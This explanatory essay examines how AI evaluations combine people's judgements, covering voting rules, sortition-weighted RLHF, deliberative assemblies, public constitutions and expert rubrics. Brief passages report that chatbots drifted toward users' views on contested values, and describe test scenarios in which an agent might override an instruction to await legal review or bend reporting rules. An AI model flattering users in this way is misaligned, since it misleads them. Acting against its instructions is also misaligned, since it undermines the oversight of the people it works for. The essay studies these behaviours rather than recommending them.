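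The theorem is about rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Ratings can show this, but only if one rater's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's. Raters also have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports. The median removes the incentive in this case, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. An organised political group would have an obvious reason to misreport if it knew its ratings would shape a popular chatbot.

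Conitzer and colleagues point out that the voters need not be people. An evaluator can treat each criterion in a rubric as a voter that ranks the systems under evaluation. An evaluator who combines only these rankings faces Arrow's problem even when working alone. Evaluators usually avoid it by adding up weighted scores, which assumes that a point for accuracy is comparable with a point for equal treatment.

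### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same answers, a stated rule combines their rankings, and the reward model is then trained on the combined ranking. The developer could publish the rule, and critics could work out what ranking a different rule would have produced.

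An explicit rule is not enough if the reward model cannot represent its results. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. As a crude example, suppose a model scores answers only by length. Raters usually prefer the shorter of two answers, but they all prefer a 200-word answer to a 190-word one that leaves out the opposing side. The model learns that shorter is better and gets the unanimous case wrong. The standard voting rules never overrule a unanimous preference. The proof does not establish how often reward models do so.

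Developers could also ask each rater for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters split into two opposing groups, which one comparison per person cannot do. Recording which comparisons came from the same person is an easy precaution, since no later analysis could recover that information.

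Some researchers want collective choice to extend well beyond the ratings. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify decisions throughout development in which the public has a stake:

- whether to build a system for this use at all
- which data to collect and how to select them
- which labels to use, and how to combine conflicting ones
- which type of model to build, since this affects how explainable it is and how much energy it uses
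- what to optimise, and how to trade accuracy against fairness, safety and cost

They argue that these decisions correspond to different problems in social choice theory. Some resemble electing a committee, where the aim is a good set of options, and some resemble dividing a fixed budget. Others call for *epistemic* voting, which treats votes as evidence about a fact. This last category is useful for contested purposes because a majority of raters may be good evidence that a crime figure is wrong, but a majority in favour of housing families first is not the same kind of evidence.

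Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework but have not tested it on a real system. They accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set those weights. The council would also need a rule for combining its members' judgements, so at some point people have to accept a procedure they did not vote on.

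### Choosing the voters

The choice of raters can matter as much as the rule for combining their judgements. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, which use *sortition*, or selection by lot, to find members who resemble the population.

They started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbot responses and the raters' demographic details. They drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then used DPO to train copies of a Llama model on four versions of the data.

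| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| All raters, weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| The lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| PRISM's own subset representing the United States | 230 | 9,541 |

GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions for comparing the models. The questions were based on a public constitution, a list of 75 principles that a separate group of Americans had drawn up for an AI system. GPT-5.2 also served as the judge, ranking the models' answers to each question five times.

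With the largest Llama model (8 billion parameters), the panel's version beat the version trained on all raters 61.8% of the time and the version trained on PRISM's American subset 57.6% of the time. The version that weighted all the raters beat the unweighted version only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for two smaller models.

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback can bring a model closer to the values of a representative public. An effect in that direction is plausible, but the 61.8% figure probably overstates its size. The researchers prove that weighted training has the same objective as training on a lottery panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representativeness alone explained the gain, the two versions should have done about equally well. The panel's extra advantage may come from the particular 145 people, since the main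 experiment used only one panel, or from training repeatedly on a small dataset. The researchers partly tested the second explanation by shortening the training for both small datasets. The order stayed the same, and the gaps shrank slightly.

The 52.0% is a better guide to the effect of weighting, but it is not a pure measure either, because the weighted version also gave prolific raters no more influence per person than occasional ones. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were recorded as being in the United States, so the panel resembled Americans in age or religion more than in where they lived. The lottery changed only who voted. DPO still combined the voters' judgements in its usual way, which tends towards the Borda count, as Shirali and colleagues describe.

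### Does there have to be one winner?

A chatbot can give several views, or different answers to different people. Sorensen and colleagues described three targets for this kind of pluralism in 2024, which Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) summarise in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*:

- *Overton* pluralism means that the responses cover the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.
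- *Steerable* pluralism means that the model can adopt a particular set of values on request.
- *Distributional* pluralism means that the responses, taken together, reflect how common each view is in a population.

If a user asked whether the state should restrict abortion, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would set out all the main positions. A steerable one could argue from a Catholic or a libertarian standpoint at the user's request. A distributional one might defend a position in 30% of its answers because 30% of the population holds it.

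An evaluator could measure the first target by listing the views and asking people who hold each one whether an answer represents it. Suppose four views are held by 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the population, and only people who hold the first two say the answer represents their view. The answer then represents half the views and 80% of the people. The evaluator has to choose which figure to report and which views are reasonable enough to list. For a question about the causes of global warming, the result would depend mostly on which views are listed.

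The distributional target is close to an old idea in voting theory, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a *maximal lottery*. When majorities form a cycle, this rule picks a winner at random, using probabilities that no other option or lottery can beat on average. In the example with 23 voters, it picks X about 27% of the time, Y 64% and Z 9%. When one option beats every other, as A does in the first example, that option always wins. A lottery could work for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, but it would be a poor way for a city to decide whether its housing list is fair.

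Vishwarupe and colleagues see a deeper problem with judging responses in bulk, which is that a good distributional score can hide the disagreement it is supposed to represent. A chatbot that agreed with every user would reproduce the population's mix of views almost perfectly, but no user would encounter an opposing view. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions about contested values, both models tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons.

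### What the count leaves out

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that aggregation can go wrong before anyone votes, because someone has already decided what people can vote on. For example, housing applicants might have a say in how much "vulnerability" should count but no way to object to being scored for it at all. Mushkani uses the term *ontological flattening* for turning a disputed, local meaning into a fixed technical category that people then treat as neutral.

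The paper's examples include Mushkani's earlier project on images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Raters then compared pairs of images by these criteria, and the researchers turned the majority votes into training data. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons ended without a preference. A rater might have found both images equally good, been torn between them or felt that neither showed enough. A training method that requires a winner for each pair loses those distinctions. This project was unusually careful to let participants define the criteria, which suggests that the problem is hard to avoid.

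Mushkani accepts that AI systems need categories, and considers the resulting simplification acceptable if the system's scope is limited, its designers document their reasons and keep a record of alternatives and dissent, and the people it affects can seek a revision or appeal.

The main reply to objections of this kind is that someone must still decide. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) observe in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that any system with the power to act follows some policy, because every way of handling a situation leads to some outcome. In one of their test scenarios, an AI agent detects a chemical leak at an industrial site while its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review. The agent cannot avoid the choice by explaining both sides, because waiting also has consequences. Likewise, while a council postpones its verdict on the housing list, flats are still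 allocated according to the current list.

A system may not follow even a well-founded verdict. Libert and colleagues ran nine leading models through three such scenarios, and rewording alone sometimes changed how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points. People who have voted on how an agent should handle a leak need to know that it will do the same thing when an engineer phrases the report differently.

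An evaluator who has to reach a verdict is justified in using an aggregation rule, but not in hiding what the rule leaves out. The evaluator can name the rule before anyone votes, so that nobody can choose it to get the result they favour, and afterwards report whether other common rules would have produced a different winner. The evaluator can also let raters reject the question or the categories, and record their reasons. In the first example, the company could announce that A won by majority rule, that B would have won the Borda count, and that forty of the 100 raters ranked A last. Those forty would still have lost, but they would know that the result depended on the choice of rule.

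## What does public deliberation add?

The forty raters who lost that vote never heard why the other sixty preferred answer A, and the sixty never had to defend their choice. An aggregation rule counts the judgements people already hold, whereas public deliberation first gives them time, evidence and a chance to argue with people who disagree. It usually takes place in a *minipublic*, a group of residents who study and discuss a question and are typically chosen by lot to resemble the population.

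An ordinary poll asks people what they think now, and on most policy questions they have thought very little. This is reasonable, according to Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, because one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything, so studying the issue is hardly worth the effort. One opinion matters more in a group of a dozen. Polls about a new technology have another weakness, because people's views may change rapidly as they learn more, while the values behind those views tend to stay the same (*What Do We Want From AI?*, Issues in Science and Technology).

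If a city wanted a minipublic to advise on its housing list, it would probably go through these steps:

1. Organisers invite residents at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group matches the city on characteristics such as age, gender and neighbourhood.
2. Members read a briefing with the arguments for and against each option. People with opposing views have checked it first.
3. They discuss the options in small groups, with a moderator who keeps quiet about his or her own opinion.
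4. They put questions to experts who disagree with each other.
5. They agree on recommendations, or each member answers a confidential questionnaire.

Members of citizens' juries (up to about two dozen people) and of the larger citizens' assemblies try to agree on recommendations. Members of a *deliberative poll* make no joint decision but answer the same questions before and after the event, which makes it easier to measure how the event affected their opinions.

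When researchers running earlier deliberative polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Mailing everyone the briefing would be much cheaper, but these results suggest it may not have the same effect as deliberation.

### America in One Room

There are good reasons to expect discussion between political opponents to make matters worse. People tend to attack arguments they dislike and accept the ones they like. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also describes a "law of group polarization", in which groups drift towards extremes because their members hear a lopsided set of arguments and want to fit in. Organizers of deliberative polls try to counter the first cause with balanced briefings and the second with a final questionnaire that nobody else in the group sees.

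Fishkin and colleagues tested this with America in One Room. They brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and 523 stayed to the end. A comparison group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions over the same period without briefing or discussion.

Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers focused on 26 that sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one extreme (0 or 10), at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned towards that party's extreme.

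The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 policy proposals. By the researchers' count, the change was statistically significant on 20 compared with the control group. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, while Republican opposition rose from 63% to 71%, so the gap narrowed only because Democrats moved further.

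The gap between the parties, averaged over the published ratings for all 26 proposals, fell from about 3.9 points to about 3.0, so they were still far apart.

Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the two sides converged on all 26 proposals. Some of this convergence reflects the limits of the scale, since a person at 10 can only stay there or move down. But the same limits applied to extreme members of the comparison group, and the convergence was still significant relative to theirs. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* describes all 26 proposals as significantly depolarised, which is true of these extreme members but not of the parties as a whole. It also reports that the pattern was replicated in later events on climate change and democratic reform.

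Participants also felt more warmly toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The comparison group's ratings hardly moved.

Most of the change in policy opinions did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the event. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the participants' average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by July. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on opinion appeared to "wash out", and the warmer feelings had also faded.

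Just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, and the comparison group favoured him by 4. But participants were already more liberal and more likely to have a degree before deliberating, so the gap does not measure the effect of deliberation alone. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found an effect, mostly among people with middling views. They traced part of this effect to opinion changes during the weekend, which raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and about 6 among those with middling views.

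They argue that fading opinions are not a problem for public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. That seems right for a single decision. It fits a standing rule, such as one for a housing list, less well, because a year later even the panel's members may no longer hold the opinions behind the rule. The city could honestly say that a cross-section of residents reached this conclusion after studying the question, but not that residents agree with it.

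### Telling good deliberation from bad

Researchers assess the discussion itself and its effect on people's reasoning, as well as changes of opinion, because people can change their minds without deliberating well, for example when a demagogue persuades them.

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index. Coders read a transcript and score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or should not do.

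| What coders look at | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Others interrupt the speaker | The speaker can speak freely |
| Level of justification | A demand with no reason | More than one complete reason |
| Content of justification | The interests of the speaker's own group | The common good |
| Respect | Ignoring or belittling other groups, demands and counter-arguments | Acknowledging their worth |
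| Constructive politics | Repeating a fixed position | Proposing a compromise |

The index was designed for parliamentary debates, and it gives higher scores to people who argue like parliamentarians. A woman who describes two winters in a shelter may give a housing assembly its most useful information and still score poorly on justification. The scores also don't measure whether anyone listened.

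The Deliberative Reason Index, which Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) use in *How Deliberation Happens*, looks for an effect on the listeners. Participants rate a list of *considerations*, such as "people who have waited longest deserve priority", and then rank the policy options. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate (c) and how strongly their rankings of the options correlate (p). Then

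DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |c − p| over all pairs.

The idea is that if people's preferences follow from their reasons, two people who agree about the considerations should agree to a similar extent about the options. Here is an invented group of three:

| Pair | Considerations (c) | Preferences (p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

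The average gap is 0.2, so the group scores 0.6. Ana and Carla on their own would score 1, the highest possible result, because they disagree about the options as much as they disagree about the considerations. Ben and Carla would score only 0.2, because they see the issue differently but lean slightly towards the same policies. This suggests that something other than the listed considerations is influencing at least one of them.

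The index suits contested purposes well because a group can score well without reaching a consensus. But it measures only consistency. If a slanted briefing persuaded everyone of the same falsehoods and the same policy, all the correlations would be 1, and so would the score. An evaluator would still need to check the briefing, and would learn more from how the index changed during the event than from its final value.

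### Public input into chatbots

AI companies have tried asking the public how their chatbots should behave. The fullest example uses Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The language model first revises its own answers using the principles and learns from the revisions. Feedback based on the constitution then replaces human ratings in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's staff normally write the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when about 1,000 American adults wrote one.

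The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that scored well across both. A statement's score is the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with 80% support in each group scores 0.64, while one with 98% in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.49, so strong support in one group cannot easily make up for weaker support in the other.

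The researchers then merged duplicates and reworded the statements so that a model could use them to compare two answers. For example, a statement that AI should not be racist has to become an instruction to choose the less racist response. The resulting constitution had 75 principles, and its content overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. Sana and colleagues later used the same 75 principles to write the questions for their sortition experiment.

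Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and a baseline model on the company's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless. In a test for stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse. The two models' answers reflected similar political opinions.

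The experiment showed that a company can turn public input into a working model without making it noticeably less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because the participants did not judge the finished model in any of these tests. The process was also not deliberation as Fishkin and colleagues use the word. Participants read each other's statements, but they had no briefing, no experts to question and no discussion in which to answer objections.

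For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to sample requests. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the Spec, and it revised the document in response to some of the disagreements, which it selected itself. Like the Anthropic experiment, the project collected more detailed opinions than an ordinary poll would, but they were still opinions people already held.

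### An assembly in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, came closer to the full process in 2026. The county invited randomly selected residents to spend three weekends working out how its government should use AI. Sanford (2026), in *The Newsfeed*, traces the idea partly to articles by local news organisations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that these organisations had found local governments in Washington State using AI without clear policies. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* describes how the residents discussed their shared values, heard from experts, debated policies and finalised recommendations for the county council.

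They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, with what New America calls strong consensus. The themes included transparency, accountability, privacy, environmental impact and human oversight, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Council members told the station that they would consider writing the recommendations into law.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes 40 residents starting work in early May, and New America also gives 40. KNKX, Sanford and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* all report 29, and Mehr Demokratie adds that the group worked for around 40 hours. If 11 of 40 members dropped out, the organisers would need to check whether the remaining 29 still resembled the county.

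The assembly also lacked the comparison group that made America in One Room informative. The approved list shows what these residents could agree on, but not how much the three weekends changed their minds or whether a second assembly would have written a similar list.

### Keeping the disagreement on record

When a purpose is contested, methods that look for consensus can hide the disagreement. In the Anthropic experiment, the statements that failed to win over both groups included one that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither appears in the public's constitution, so a reader of its 75 principles would not know that the participants had split over which should come first.

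Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to keep such disputes in the document. They have in mind national AI models for public use, with Denmark as their example. A body of citizens and developers would mark every provision with one of three labels:

- *Settled* means that deliberation produced a text without serious objection. Most provisions should be settled, including those grounded in human rights.
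- *Contested* means that disagreement in good faith remains. The constitution then contains a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who proposed each and why.
- *Underdetermined* means that the constitution deliberately leaves a question open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. An example is a model that operates in several countries with conflicting laws.

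Anyone who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, that it belongs to a social group and not just scattered individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. These tests stop people from using the label to avoid hard decisions.

The tests would handle several of the disputes about the political chatbot quite well. The claim that human activity has caused most recent warming fails the third test, so disagreement among voters would not be enough to mark it as contested. The question of whether neutrality requires equal space for each side could pass, if the disagreement survives discussion and follows some social division. The minimum wage is harder, because the third test has no label for factual questions that economists have not yet settled. The second test also seems too strict, since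 an objection can be good even if the people who share it have nothing else in common.

Beltoft and colleagues compare minority versions to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. A record of dissent also lets people notice if the same group loses every time. They want the same body to draft both versions, because a separate author might write the minority's text less well and weaken its case. They leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. It could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the main version by default or pass the case to a person.

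Nobody has yet run this process with real citizens. Beltoft and colleagues simulated it with 1,000 imaginary citizens, some of them malicious, and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Under the most damaging strategy, in which malicious citizens propose harmful provisions, at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs, as long as no more than 55% of citizens were malicious. But the simulation assumes that all the developers are honest, and when three quarters or more of the citizens were malicious, committees without developers typically adopted almost only harmful provisions.

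The simulation also labels every provision in advance as harmful or harmless. That is a fair way to study sabotage, but no such labels exist when a purpose is contested. The committee fell behind even when everyone was honest, with 465 items still waiting for review at the end of an average run.

### The case against

Critics often complain that the organisers of minipublics decide the outcome when they frame the question. In America in One Room, the organisers chose the 47 proposals. In the Anthropic experiment, researchers supplied some of the opening statements and removed submissions they considered irrelevant. Beltoft and colleagues accept that whoever designs a participatory process must start by making value judgements that no participant has authorised.

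Careful design can greatly reduce slant in the information participants receive. In Dallas, advisers with different political views vetted the briefings, the small groups chose the questions for the experts, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Their opinions moved left on four of the five subjects, which might look suspicious, but moved right on the economy.

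Missing options are harder to deal with, because an assembly asked how to rank applicants for housing cannot easily reply that the city should build more flats. The best remedy is to let members rewrite or reject the question. Snohomish County seems to have allowed for this, since KNKX reports that local leaders wanted to know how the government should use AI, "or if it should at all".

Critics also doubt that a small group can speak for everyone. Snohomish County has more than 870,000 residents, as Barrett and Greene note, so each of the 29 members represented about 30,000 people who had not elected them. A group of 29 is also too small to support precise claims about the public. On a question that splits people evenly, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the 523 people in Dallas. The real uncertainty is larger, because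 people who give up three weekends probably differ from those who decline.

The usual reply is that a group needs no mandate to give advice. The elected county council still makes the decision, and it hears reasons and objections it might not have thought of. This reply is convincing as long as everyone treats the result as advice. It also suggests reading a minipublic's reasons more closely than its vote counts, since a good argument does not depend on sample size. Whether public recommendations should ever be binding is a separate question about authority.

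If the results are only advice, those who asked for them can ignore them. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, they listen but don't have to act, which she called tokenism. At the top, citizens hold real power. Both companies' projects belong in the middle. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the public exercise to its constitution, on being accessible to people with disabilities, but the company decided what to add.

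Beltoft and colleagues concede that "participation washing", in which an organisation asks for opinions and disregards them, is hard to prevent through design. An organisation could at least make it visible by promising, before the event, to publish every recommendation with its response and its reasons for any rejection. This would not force it to follow good advice, but journalists, customers and participants could see what it had turned down.

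The most important objection for evaluation is that general principles may not decide particular cases. Even if an assembly voted unanimously that the housing list should be "fair, transparent and humane", a caseworker would still not know whether to house a rough sleeper or an evicted family.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the problem with the work of judges. A legal rule gets much of its meaning from the cases where courts have applied it. When rules and precedents do not settle a new case, a judge must balance the competing interests and give reasons, which then guide later judges. Caputo therefore discusses Constitutional AI alongside case-based reasoning, in which a system works from cases that people have already decided.

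Minipublics can work this way too. As well as writing principles, the housing assembly could choose between two realistic but invented applicants in each of twenty or thirty pairs, and explain each choice. The organisers could then give only the principles to a second group and ask it to decide the same pairs. Where the second group made the same choices as the assembly, the principles would probably be clear enough for a rubric. Any mismatches would show the assembly which principles to make more specific, or which disagreements to record as contested.

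## What can experts ratify?

An assembly that decides between pairs of housing applicants still leaves a lot of work to specialists. Residents may agree that the people most likely to die outdoors should come first, but they will probably need doctors to say which illnesses make a winter outdoors most dangerous. *Expert ratification* means that qualified people accept, amend or reject the criteria or verdicts proposed for an evaluation. It covers four acts, and someone well placed to perform one may have no special claim to perform the others.

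| Act | Example from the housing list | What justifies relying on the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | A doctor lists the illnesses that make sleeping outdoors dangerous | Knowledge of what can matter, including things outsiders would miss |
| Applying criteria | A nurse decides whether a file shows severe heart disease | A record of accurate and consistent judgements on similar files |
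| Settling disagreements | A senior doctor decides between two nurses who read a file differently | Better evidence or skill if they disagree about a fact; a mandate or a fair procedure if they disagree about values |
| Approving the verdict | A panel declares the ranking fair enough to use | Authority to decide for the people affected, and a duty to answer to them |

An expert's check of the facts can easily be mistaken for approval of the whole ranking. A city might ask a heart specialist to check the list of illnesses and later announce that medical experts had approved the ranking, even though she never considered whether illness should count for more than years spent homeless. LaCroix distinguishes a system's shareholders, the companies behind it, from its stakeholders, the people it affects, and argues that institutions must determine how stakeholders can contest an evaluation. The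 specialist's knowledge of heart disease does not make her a representative of either group.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nonetheless agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. An experienced firefighter judging whether a floor is about to give way may meet both conditions, but someone forecasting distant political events does not. People can feel equally sure in either situation, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide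 to whether their intuition is reliable.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) compared studies of judgement across professions. Studies had found good judgement among livestock judges, weather forecasters and chess masters, and poor judgement among parole officers, stockbrokers and people who select job applicants. Doctors and nurses had done well in some studies and badly in others. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to the tasks. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems recur, and when they can find out whether they were right.

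Some parts of a disputed purpose meet these conditions. A nurse who decides that an applicant's breathing problem needs treatment today will often learn within hours whether she was right. A prediction that an applicant will keep a tenancy takes a year or more to check. The city only sees how tenancies turn out for people who got a flat, so caseworkers who wrongly turn someone down may never find out. For the political chatbot, a statistician can check a crime figure against the records, and an editor could learn which phrases conservatives or progressives find loaded if someone regularly asked people in both groups.

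Nothing comparable exists for deciding whether preventing deaths should come before sparing children a year in a shelter. With experience, a caseworker may weigh the two more consistently, but not necessarily more correctly. The city can find out how many people died and how the children did at school, but no later event will show that she gave the two the right weight.

### Are there moral experts?

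If feedback can't establish expertise about values, perhaps skill in argument can. The philosopher Peter Singer defended this view in *Moral Experts* (1972). Anyone who thinks that some people have worse moral judgement than others must also accept that some have better. Working out what to do takes information, clear concepts and valid reasoning, so someone with training in moral argument and time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without them. Moral philosophers also have practice in spotting common mistakes, such as when people contradict themselves, overlook someone whom a decision will hurt, or rely on a distinction they can't defend.

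The best argument on the other side is that nobody can tell who the experts are. Sarah McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, points out that there is no independent check on a moral adviser's record. A farmer who knows no meteorology can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but a council that wants moral advice can only compare it with its own moral views, which are what it wanted help with. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both have doctorates and excellent arguments and still give the housing office opposite advice.

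Training does not seem to protect philosophers from irrelevant influences either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

Singer's case is most convincing when applied to skill at finding and testing reasons, while McGrath's objection applies mainly to deferring to someone's conclusions. An evaluator can accept both by asking philosophers what a good answer should consider, but not which side should win.

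### Criteria written by philosophers

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, built a test for AI models along these lines. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system acts on its own and might, say, bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion covers one feature of good or bad reasoning and has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed every rubric and could edit it before the research team checked it. They ended up with 23,018 criteria. (Developers have hired experts for other fields too, as Scale AI did for law and finance in PRBench and the company Forum AI does for subjects such as geopolitics.)

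The criteria are supposed to reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it reaches. To test this, experts wrote high-quality arguments about 30 of the dilemmas, and a second group wrote equally careful arguments for the opposite conclusions. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is encouraging, although 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias. The test also could not detect assumptions that both groups shared. More than 80% of the experts who wrote the criteria came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and nearly three quarters were men.

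Expert criteria can also be badly written. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that badly written criteria explain much of the AI models' apparent weakness on MoReBench. The benchmark's instructions told experts to include only what most good responses would contain. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to check 11,450 criteria against that rule and rewrite those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 AI models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

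Some of the original criteria seem too demanding. They bundle several requirements together, although the instructions specified one requirement per criterion. But general criteria are easier to satisfy. After the rewrite, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0, and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. The new criteria may be fairer or just less demanding. People with the original experts' training would have to ratify the new wording before anyone could treat the higher scores as meeting the experts' standard.

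Zhu and Lazar's other experiment suggests that AI models would be better used to draft criteria for experts to correct, which is close to what they recommend. Rubrics written by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' rubrics contained, and models also raised relevant points that the experts had missed.

### Measuring agreement

Once there are criteria, an evaluator can test whether experts apply them the same way. If two editors each decide whether 100 chatbot answers are neutral, for example, the simplest measure of their *inter-rater agreement* is the share of answers on which they give the same verdict.

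| | Editor B: neutral | Editor B: slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Editor A: neutral | 80 | 8 |
| Editor A: slanted | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each of them calls 88% of the answers neutral, so they would often agree even if neither had read anything. Two people who gave random verdicts at those rates would agree 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 78.9% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the editors get from that baseline towards perfect agreement:

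κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The editors score low because they rarely agree on which answers are slanted. Of the 20 answers that at least one editor objected to, both objected to only four.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

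The editors disagree on 16% of the answers. Of their 200 combined verdicts, 176 are "neutral", and two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ 21.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.212, or about 0.25. Alpha is close to kappa here, but it also works with more raters, missing verdicts, and scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others.

### How far doctors agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether chatbots' answers met 34 consensus criteria. The physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time.

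Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 of the physicians. They found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. This implies more agreement than OpenAI's range, probably because OpenAI's main measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

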